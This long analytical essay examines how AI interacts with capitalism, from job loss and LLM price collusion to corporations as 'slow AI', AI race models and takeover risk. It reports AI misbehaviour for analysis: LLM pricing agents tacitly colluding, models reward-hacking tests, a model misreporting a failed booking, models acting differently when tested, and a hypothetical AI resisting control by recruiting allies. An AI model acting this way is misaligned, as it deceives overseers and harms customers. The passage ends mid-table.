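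Defenders of the market point out that earlier technologies created many new jobs. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), predicts that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces.

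According to the same report, about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid 40 per cent of jobs. Butterick quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's remark that for workers "the short run can be a lifetime". New jobs that go to other people thirty years later do not help the workers who lose theirs now.

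### Algorithms that keep prices high

Owners can also gain at the expense of customers. Competition normally keeps prices down because each seller can win business by undercutting the others. Cartels are illegal because they prevent this undercutting, but algorithms may prevent it without any agreement between sellers. Unlike personalised prices, the resulting prices can be the same for everybody.

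Emilio Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with *Q-learning*, an old method in which a program tries actions, records how well they pay and gradually favours the best. Two such programs set prices in a simulated market, round after round. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used almost the same market, in which seller $i$ sells

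$$q_i = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units at price $p_i$, and each unit costs 1 to make. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. Working through this formula gives the following profits per round.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would, 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
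| A cuts its price to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

A earns 7.5 more for one round by cutting its price. But if B responds by charging the competitive price and A has to follow, A earns 11.4 less in each round that this lasts. High prices can therefore survive if each seller expects the other to retaliate. Calvano's programs learned to keep prices high in this way. They typically gained 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while before both returned to the high price.

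The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which is impractical for any shop. Fish and colleagues removed that obstacle by using GPT-4, which needs no such training. They ran 42 simulations of 300 rounds each. They instructed each model to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, and the two models could communicate only through their prices. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. Profits came close to a monopolist's when the instructions repeated that profit was the aim, and prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more.

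The models' written plans help explain this. When the researchers replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model charged substantially more. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that when models chose how much of several goods to produce, they divided the market between them.

Evidence from real markets is rarer. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing, such as faster reactions to rivals. In the first version of their study, published in 2020, margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations if both had adopted the software. Margins did not rise if only one had, or at stations without a local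 competitor. This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations to predict demand. The increase also took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs learning. A margin is the part of the price above the station's costs, so the price drivers paid rose by a much smaller percentage.

People can also keep prices high without an agreement. Fish and colleagues cite research in which managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while less able ones undercut their rivals and earned less. A pricing model may amplify the harm by making every shop set prices as the more skilled managers did. It also makes the harm harder to correct, because competition law mostly prohibits agreements, and the shops may not have made one. Daniel Glad, an American antitrust official, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But a prosecutor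 who finds only an instruction to maximise profit may struggle to prove an offence.

### Competition among AI companies

Several parts of the AI supply chain have few sellers. By 2025 Nvidia designed most of the chips that train AI models, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured nearly all the most advanced ones, and ASML of the Netherlands was the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60 per cent of the world market for cloud computing. Microsoft also had a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had stakes in Anthropic. Both laboratories rent computers from their investors. Butterick cites an estimate that companies will invest $700 billion in AI in 2026, and few newcomers can raise money on that scale.

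Concentration has not yet led to the high prices that usually make people worry about monopoly. AI is getting cheaper quickly, and free open-weight models are good enough for many purposes. Customers also keep most of the benefit. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI had been worth about $97 billion to American users in 2024, based on how much money people would want in return for giving it up for a month. The main suppliers' American revenue from it was about $7 billion.

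These are strong points against a simple story of monopoly, but competition has mainly reduced the price of abilities that several companies already have. Whoever has the best model can still charge more for it. Open-weight models weaken the laboratories' hold on the market but do little to weaken the companies that supply chips and data centres, because the models still need both to run. Housing and food may also be expensive even if AI is cheap. Butterick notes that even if labour cost nothing, goods would still require energy and raw materials.

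### From money to political power

AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign organisation that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million for the 2026 elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation. The industry is therefore divided over regulation, but both sides have far more money to spend on politics than ordinary voters do.

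Butterick also points to an AI executive who endorsed the winning presidential candidate and then received broad powers in the government. He gives no name, but the description fits Elon Musk, who spent over $250 million on the 2024 election. That money came mostly from cars and rockets, so the episode is good evidence that wealth buys influence, but not that AI has changed how much influence it buys.

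The third step, from lost jobs to lost political weight, does not always follow, because votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Retired people do no paid work and cannot strike, yet politicians in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions.

Butterick's partial answer is that pensioners have rights under public law. If AI companies provided food or health care directly, people would have only a contract, and a company could withdraw benefits from its critics in ways the US Constitution forbids to the government. But he reaches this outcome by calling it "inconceivable" that American AI companies would consent to high taxes that pay for public benefits. Governments do not normally need a company's consent to tax it. Companies would have to be powerful enough to block the tax, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

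Butterick's other evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from a single resource relies less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Venezuela was a stable democracy for decades before Hugo Chávez used oil revenue to consolidate his power. By Butterick's figures, the United States gets 48 per cent of its federal revenue from income taxes and 36 per cent from payroll taxes, so a collapse in employment would also make its government less reliant on taxing its citizens.

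Norway, however, has remained a robust democracy and has put its surplus oil revenue into a public fund now worth over $2 trillion. Butterick replies that even Norway has had problems, such as loose public spending and high drop-out rates, but these fall far short of the end of democracy. Norway also had strong institutions before it found oil in the 1960s, and it set up a state company to develop the oil, whereas private companies own most of the AI industry. The comparison is a reason to decide who will own and tax AI while most voters still have jobs, but it does not support a prediction that democracy will fail, let alone that people will permanently lose their influence over the economy.

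## Is a corporation already a misaligned superintelligence?

Butterick treats AI companies as powerful organisations run by people. Some science-fiction writers go further and argue that a company is a kind of AI, and is already the runaway machine that AI researchers fear.

The best-known example of that machine is the *paperclip maximiser*. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.

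### Companies as "slow AI"

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in December 2017, the British writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began letting people register a company for a fee. A company is a legal person with goals, and it can replace anyone who works for it, including the chief executive.

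Stross distinguishes a company's overt goal, such as making beer or electric cars, from the goal of bringing in revenue, which all companies share. A company that fails to bring in revenue goes bust or is bought by a bigger one. Usually it earns revenue by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes it tries to change its surroundings instead. Car makers, for example, lobbied for laws that favoured cars. Stross blames the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it, for about 1.25 million road deaths a year.

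That figure overstates the harm done by the pursuit of revenue, since people would want to travel quickly even if nobody profited from it. But Stross is right that a powerful organisation pursuing a proxy objective of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied can do enormous harm without anyone wanting to hurt people.

Ted Chiang made the same comparison that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). According to the extracts in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), he starts from Elon Musk's version of the paperclip story, in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the whole planet with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine would never ask whether this was a good idea. Then he realised that machines without insight already surround us, and "we just call them corporations".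 He grants that people who run companies are capable of insight, but thinks capitalism teaches them to replace their own judgement with the market's. He thinks technology billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they themselves behave that way.

People draw two opposite conclusions from the comparison. Chiang concludes that corporations are the real danger and superintelligence is a distraction. Others reason that people have lived with corporations for centuries and mostly benefited from them, so a superintelligence should be no more dangerous than a corporation.

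The resemblance alone supports neither conclusion. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He likens Chiang's argument to saying that because stars are the real fusion power plants, nobody will ever build one on Earth. He does agree that companies and superintelligences would be alike in some ways, because both pursue a goal without caring about everything people value. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A superintelligence might also understand what people want and have no reason to provide it, in which case the comparison makes AI more worrying.

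He also points out that Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the worry before Silicon Valley took it up, so the billionaires' psychology can't explain where it came from.

Chiang argues more directly that "superintelligence" is such a vague idea that one could just as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who only proves theorems. That is a good reason to be unsure what a superintelligence would be like, but it is reassuring only if nearly all the possible kinds are safe. Alexander's reply doesn't refute Chiang's criticism of capitalism, since companies can be dangerous whether or not AI is.

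### What a company cannot do

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, compares the two feature by feature. It uses the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play the board game Go in 2010. The company could pick its strongest player, but thousands of colleagues would hardly improve that player's moves, and the world champion would still win. Designing an aircraft is different because engineers can divide the work. Boeing's best airliner is probably far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone.

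Some arithmetic shows why extra people help so little when they can't divide a task. Suppose each person proposes one plan, and the company always chooses the best. Suppose also that the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. (These numbers are invented.)

| People who propose a plan | Expected quality of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
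| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

The first nine extra people add 31 points, and the last 900 add only 15. Even these figures overstate the company's gains, because colleagues often think alike and managers do not always recognise the best plan. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its most important moves looked like a mistake to a professional commentator, and a committee of good players would probably have rejected it.

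Bostrom denied that companies are superintelligences. He thought they were too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and noted that they do many things much worse than one person can. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably could not have invented Einstein's theory of general relativity.

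The table compares a company with a superintelligence of the kind that Bostrom and Arbital have in mind.

| Feature | Company | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Revenue, mixed with the aims of owners, managers and staff | Possibly one fixed goal |
| Speed | No faster than its people when each step depends on the last | Might act before people could react |
| Ability | Far above any member on work it can divide, but seldom above the best member on strategy | Far above any human in practically every field |
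| Copying | Has to find and train each new worker | Extra copies cost almost nothing apart from the hardware |
| Self-improvement | Can reorganise its staff but not redesign their brains | Could improve its own code and hardware |
| Human staff | Depends on people who can refuse, leak or resign | Might not need any |
| Law and rivals | Faces governments and companies whose people are just as able | Might overpower them if its lead were large enough |

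Some of the right-hand column is already true of ordinary AI. Developers can run many copies of one model, and AI already writes several times as fast as a human debater. The single goal and the overwhelming lead are more speculative. If several companies built similar systems at about the same time, each system would have rivals. A real system might also have muddled goals, as a company does, whereas the paperclip maximiser is ruthless by definition. So the table gives reasons to think a superintelligence could be much more dangerous than a company, but it does not show how likely anyone is to build one.

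A company's human members limit how much harm it will do. Arbital cites tobacco companies as firms that behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but their directors and employees would still object to a plan that killed everyone, including themselves. They also have private interests that differ from the company's. A manager who had a rival's chief executive murdered, for example, would take most of the legal risk while the company got most of the benefit.

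Companies are not very good at preserving themselves either. By Stross's figures, a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20.

Regulators restrain companies from outside. Stross credits them with making cars much safer, but he thinks they often fail, either because the industry captures them or because they are too slow. He thinks the European Union's 2011 rule on website cookies, for instance, would have been useful in the mid-1990s. He says regulation would work even worse against true AI, because it would develop too fast for the law. In 2017 he saw little sign that such AI was coming soon. Still, his concession that AI would be harder to regulate helps the novelty view, because a society could learn to control its companies and remain unable to control its machines.

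### Does the law force companies to maximise profit?

People who make this comparison often say that American law obliges every company to maximise shareholder returns. Such a duty would give a company a fixed goal, rather like the paperclip maximiser's. But even the blog Boing Boing, which endorsed Stross's analogy, called the supposed duty to put profit above everything a "lie".

In a 2014 case about the retailer Hobby Lobby, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim that corporate law requires companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else". With its owners' agreement, a company may spend more on controlling pollution than the law demands. By then, over half the states also recognised "benefit corporations", which pursue both profit and a public benefit. The law professor Lyman Johnson, in *Corporate Law After Hobby Lobby*, defends the court's reading and says that state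 law essentially does not prescribe what a company is for.

The position is less open in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated. A Meta shareholder sued the company's directors, arguing that most investors own shares in many companies and lose out when Meta makes money by harming the rest of the economy. The complaint cited press reports about leaked internal documents. In some of the documents, staff observed that a change to Facebook's algorithm had increased engagement but made the site "an angrier place".

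The judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024), dismissed the case. He held that a company's directors owe their duties to its shareholders as investors in that particular company, even if its business harms others. But he added that a company can change these duties in its charter.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) explains that, by default, directors may look after workers or the public only in ways that are rationally related to long-term profit, and must consider only the shareholders once they put the company up for auction. It adds that a company can write different duties into its charter, though the judge's remarks on this point were not binding. The default also leaves directors a lot of freedom. Lipshaw (2021) argues that the "business judgment rule", under which courts defer to directors, justifies almost any use of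 a company's surplus that the directors can link to its interests.

The law therefore lets most companies show restraint, and much of the pressure against it comes from investors and competitors. Some managers can resist that pressure. According to the judgment, Mark Zuckerberg owned only 13.6 per cent of Meta's equity, but his special shares gave him majority control. Meta's priorities are largely his choice, so it is misleading to describe the company as a machine that nobody can redirect.

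### A company staffed by AI agents

Most of the company limits in the table exist because companies are made of people. The analogy would be much stronger for a company that had replaced most of its people with AI agents. Stross anticipated this in 2017, when he said that companies keep each human only as long as software can't do the job more efficiently.

A company that replaced its employees with AI agents would lose people who might object to its conduct and expose it. The shareholder in the Meta lawsuit could cite internal documents because Frances Haugen had objected to what she saw at Facebook and leaked them. If agents had done the work of Haugen and her colleagues, perhaps nobody inclined to object would have seen the documents. Copies of the same model would probably react to an improper order in much the same way, so if one obeyed, the others might too. With a thousand human employees,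 one objector is enough to alert a journalist. A company of agents could also work faster than one made of people and copy its best lobbyist a thousand times.

Managers might also give worse orders. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating earned more money. People cheated more when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do. The experiment did not study real companies, but managers often give similarly vague instructions. A manager can tell an AI agent to raise profits without mentioning price-fixing, and in Fish and colleagues' simulations the models kept prices high without anyone suggesting it.

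AI agents can refuse orders too, if their developer trains them to. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which compares Claude to an employee who won't break antitrust law and asks it to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department showed that a supplier's restrictions can obstruct a very powerful customer. However, this safeguard depends on the supplier, and a company that finds it inconvenient can train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

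AI agents might even make a company easier to investigate, because software can record every instruction they receive, while managers can talk in person without leaving a record. This would help only if the law required companies to keep the records and hand them over.

Judging by employment, few companies are close to running on agents alone. Few have cut staff because of AI so far, and the drop in job advertisements that Tsyvinski and his colleagues linked to agents was mostly below senior level, which suggests that people still make the important decisions. Staff numbers are an imperfect guide, though, because a company can keep all its employees and still let agents make decisions that nobody reviews. A company that stops hiring juniors also loses some potential whistleblowers.

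A company staffed by agents could do harm in two ways that need different remedies. Suppose a tobacco company's agents do exactly what its directors want. They are aligned in the sense used here, and better alignment would only help the company sell more cigarettes. Governments would have to tax or restrict the product, or make the company's owners pay for the damage.

Suppose a nonprofit hospital uses similar agents, and they falsify patients' records because their training rewarded good results. Changing the hospital's owner would not correct the agents. The managers need a reliable way to detect the false records and must be able to retrain the agents or switch them off.

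## Would advanced AI be dangerous without capitalism?

The nonprofit hospital in that example was not chasing revenue, and its AI agents still falsified records. A critic of capitalism could answer that the company that built the agents was probably racing its competitors, which left it little time to find such faults. If so, much of the danger people attribute to advanced AI would shrink under a different economic system.

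### The economy as the source of the danger

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument at length. It draws on *post-growth* economics, which holds that rich countries should pursue wellbeing, equality and a healthy environment instead of GDP growth. Its main premise is that an economy that does not serve people or the environment is unlikely to produce AI that does. Competition, profit and speed pull developers away from safety. O'Neill and colleagues also argue that an AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn growth as a goal, and that a superintelligence with that goal might treat people as resources for its own expansion. They call these problems together the *economic alignment problem*.

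The point about haste is plausible, but the point about growth is mistaken, because a company's goal is not the same as its model's. Developers usually train a model to predict text, please the people who rate its answers and pass tests, rather than to raise GDP or their own profits. A cooperative that only wanted everyone to have enough would also need measurable targets, and might well choose the same ones.

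One of their remedies, *satisficing*, does apply to the targets themselves. It means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any of them to an extreme. In the earlier example of an app and a user with 100 units of attention, a machine that maximises engagement takes all 100. A machine required to secure at least 40 units each for engagement and wellbeing would leave the user within about half a per cent of the best possible result, wherever it settled between those limits.

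Satisficing, or aiming for a good-enough result instead of the maximum, reduces the pressure on whatever the target omits but does not remove it. It works only if someone includes wellbeing in the instruction. If the instruction mentions only engagement, the machine no longer has a reason to take everything, but nothing in the instruction limits what it takes. A very capable machine might also overshoot to be sure of meeting its target. If told to make at least a million paperclips, it could keep making and recounting them because it can never be certain of the total.

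O'Neill and colleagues also propose caps on the energy or computing power that AI may use. They would govern AI as a global commons, with rules at several levels covering data, energy and computing. AI laboratories would become nonprofits or be replaced by a single international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They prefer specialised, human-operated tools to agents that make their own decisions. Several of these ideas would help whatever the source of the danger. For example, a cap on computing power would restrain a reckless government as much as a reckless company, so a person can support it without agreeing that capitalism is the source of the danger.

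The journalist Garrison Lovely reached a similar conclusion in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that presents the struggle over AI as capitalism against humanity. Lovely takes the risk of extinction seriously and complains that socialists have been quiet about it. Lovely argues that companies are racing to build systems nobody understands and cutting corners on safety to win market share.

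Their goal is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system at least as good as people at almost any intellectual task. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely explains that an obedient AGI would appeal to businesses because it could do a worker's job without needing wages or being able to join a union. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, so switching it off might be harder than shutting down the New York Stock Exchange.

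The essay's heading for this part of the argument is "Capitalism Makes It Worse", which is a weaker claim than that capitalism is the source of the danger. Lovely's later book, *Obsolete*, treats the replacement of people by machines as a problem of political economy, according to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026).

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, blames capitalism for the job losses he expects from AI, but not for the risk that a machine might be impossible to stop. O'Neill and colleagues quote him predicting mass unemployment and adding, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". He also warns that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* from a lecture series in Hinton's name.

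### What states without capitalism did

When Lovely shared the essay online, one reader replied that the Soviet Union was not capitalist and built nuclear and biological weapons anyway. In 1980, according to the reader, it spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. It was also no more careful than capitalist countries. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed bad meat. In 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test, and officials had not told the operators enough about a known design flaw. The reader saw China as a present-day example, because its government directs and partly funds the AI industry for security, control and growth.

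Lovely answered that the essay described the world as it is, in which the leading laboratories are all corporations, and did not claim that every other system would be safe. The philosopher David Chalmers had already suggested in an interview for the essay that socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build AGI. But Lovely saw a difference in motives, since a company seeks profit while a government has to weigh growth and military advantage against stability and popular support. In Lovely's view, a company is also more likely to pass the risk of catastrophe on to everyone else.

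To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a project that would add $100 billion to its value but has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts the company and costs the public $50 trillion. The company's expected gain is about $98 billion and its expected loss is $10 billion, so it goes ahead. The public's expected loss is $1 trillion, so a government that counted this loss as its own would refuse.

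The Soviet record suggests that governments do not always take risks to the public into account. Moscow kept its biological weapons programme going after it joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Russian officials acknowledged the programme for a while under President Yeltsin but later maintained that no offensive programme had ever existed. Nobody had told the people of Sverdlovsk about the risk they bore. Lovely's distinction therefore fits accountable governments much better than governments in general, and even democracies have kept nuclear arsenals that came close to being used by mistake.

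The Soviet Union faced capitalist rivals throughout its history, so the comparison can't show what would happen in a world without capitalism. It also pursued economic growth very hard, so a post-growth economist could argue that it shared this fault with capitalism. That argument fits Chernobyl fairly well, but it's a poor explanation for the anthrax weapons, which did nothing for growth and are better explained by fear of a rival.

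Another reader thought capitalism does speed up AI development. Progress depends heavily on buying computers, and investors who buy them expect to keep the returns, while officials who spent a fifth of national income on them would not get rich from it. The first reader agreed, but doubted that the difference in speed was large enough to make the economic system the main way to understand the risk. Nobody has measured that difference. If capitalism brings advanced AI a decade sooner, safety researchers lose a lot of time, which would make Lovely's argument much stronger.

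### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how a race can make every competitor less careful, even though a disaster would ruin them all. In the paper's model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability $c$, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and $\mu$.
- Each team chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
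- The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The teams' enmity, $e$, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

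Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But if it wins, its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

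$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, they choose complete safety.

With two bitter rivals ($n = 2$, $e = 1$) and $\mu = 1.5$, each team chooses $s = 0.75$, and the race ends in disaster one time in four. With five such teams, $s$ falls to 0.3 and disaster follows seven times in ten. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for $\mu = 1.5$:

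| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later qualified part of this result, finding that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is likely to decide the race. Otherwise public knowledge reduces the danger, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

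The prize in the model need not be money. It could also be military power or prestige, and the Soviet and American space programmes competed largely for prestige. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest building trust between nations to reduce enmity.

Abolishing private companies would not necessarily end the race. Suppose two bitterly hostile states ($e = 1$) took over from five mildly hostile companies ($e = 0.5$). In the table, the risk falls from 40 to 25 per cent if nobody knows the capabilities, but only from 54 to 52 per cent if everybody does. These figures depend entirely on the values chosen, but they show why having fewer competitors may not help much if they are more hostile to each other.

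A single worldwide project would have no competitors, so in this model it would choose complete safety. That is an argument for O'Neill and colleagues' CERN-like institution. But the model assumes that a team that takes every precaution can make its AI safe.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model that drops the assumption that safety is always available. Two firms advance their technology, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both depends on how advanced the leading firm is. A firm can stop for good at any moment, but it prefers to continue as long as the proportional rise in its profits is greater than the risk of disaster. A monopolist follows the same rule, so it also accepts some danger before it stops, and a rival can lead it to accept more. With or without a rival, a firm considers only its own ruin.

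Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms stop in time if each can immediately see the other stop and each trusts the other to be rational. If that trust is too weak, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

Researchers disagree about whether real rivals would want to stop racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which competitors continue however large the shared catastrophe, because coming second is so damaging. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, because it increases the danger to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race. A lot depends on how likely each side thinks a disaster is, since a government that considers the risk negligible will race regardless of such arguments.

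### A danger that needs no competitor

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He opened by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

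Christiano's worry starts with how developers train models. A model tries something, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a person, a set of automatic tests or another model, and its score is a proxy objective. *Reward hacking* is raising that score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

Suppose a model is learning to write software, and its honest attempts pass the tests 60 per cent of the time. It can also cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A cheat passes 95 per cent of the time if the grader doesn't notice it and scores zero if the grader does. Cheating therefore scores higher on average unless the grader notices at least 37 per cent of cheats ($1 - 0.60/0.95 \approx 0.37$). On a harder task, where honest attempts pass only 10 per cent of the time, the grader would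 have to notice 89 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the grader has to notice a larger share of cheats on harder tasks, which are usually also harder to check.

This mechanism does not depend on a market. Soviet planners had the same problem with people. When they set targets for chandelier factories by weight, the factories made heavier chandeliers, as Nikita Khrushchev complained. A public laboratory training a model for a health ministry would also have to grade the model by some measure.

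In 2016, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, its researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They used the game's points as the reward, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, without finishing the race. Language models can also mislead a grader in words. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, one told customers that a failed booking had succeeded.

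So reward hacking can appear without a profit motive. But the boat's fault was obvious to anyone watching, and the case doesn't show that a slower, non-commercial developer would fail to correct such faults in a modern model. Companies in a hurry built all of today's leading models, and with more time they might have trained the models not to do this.

Cheating on a task is also far from taking over a country. One of Lovely's readers objected that today's language models mostly accept correction, and that nobody has a reason to build a ruthless machine that would predictably harm its makers. The argument about makers' motives misses Christiano's point, because reward hacking can produce a system that nobody wanted. The argument about correction is stronger, but models' good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it used to be. Christiano said that systems can recognise when they are being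 tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, training may reward a model for looking safe, and a very capable model might find that controlling the evaluator is the surest way to get a good rating.

Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but he doubted that any single current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). His percentages are one expert's judgement, and no experiment can confirm them. The evidence for reward hacking is much stronger than the evidence for any particular date.

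Social conditions matter even on his account. Gibbs reports his fear that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. Citizens might be unable to tell whether an AI, a government or a technology company was to blame. Those who already distrust their government and its technology companies would be easier to confuse, although their distrust would not have caused the AI's goals.

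### Competition in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. These are the preferences of firms that would stop if the others did, but firms risk nothing by stating them as long as nobody expects the others to stop.

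Anthropic's safety policy once included commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other companies did. The company dropped those commitments in February 2026.

The decision is good evidence that competition weakens promises of restraint, even at a company whose founders left OpenAI with safety in mind. It reveals little about capitalism in particular, because either Anthropic's need for revenue and investors or its fear that less careful developers will get ahead could explain the change of policy. Separating these explanations would require seeing how a publicly owned laboratory acted when a foreign rival was catching up. Schneier and Sanders offer Switzerland's Apertus as proof that AI need not serve profit, but it does not provide this test because it is not competing to be the most capable model.

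China comes closer to a test, since its government helps to direct the industry and has a foreign rival. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, Britain and other countries. The declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. It listed unintended problems in controlling such models among the possible causes. Chinese and American developers have continued to release more capable models since then.

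China's signature on the warning doesn't show that it will be more cautious than a country that leaves AI to private companies. A government can fully believe such a warning and still keep building AI because it fears that the United States won't stop. It can also sign partly to encourage the United States to slow down.

### Which risks need a market?

Most real cases have several causes, so the table sorts risks by the minimum conditions under which each can arise. A profit motive or rivalry can make the risks in the lower rows worse by leaving developers less time to look for faults.

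| Risk | Least it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds that hold people's attention for advertisers | Profit motive | Extra time on the product is worth money only if somebody can sell it |
| Pricing programs that keep prices high | Profit motive | The seller's aim is to earn more from each customer |
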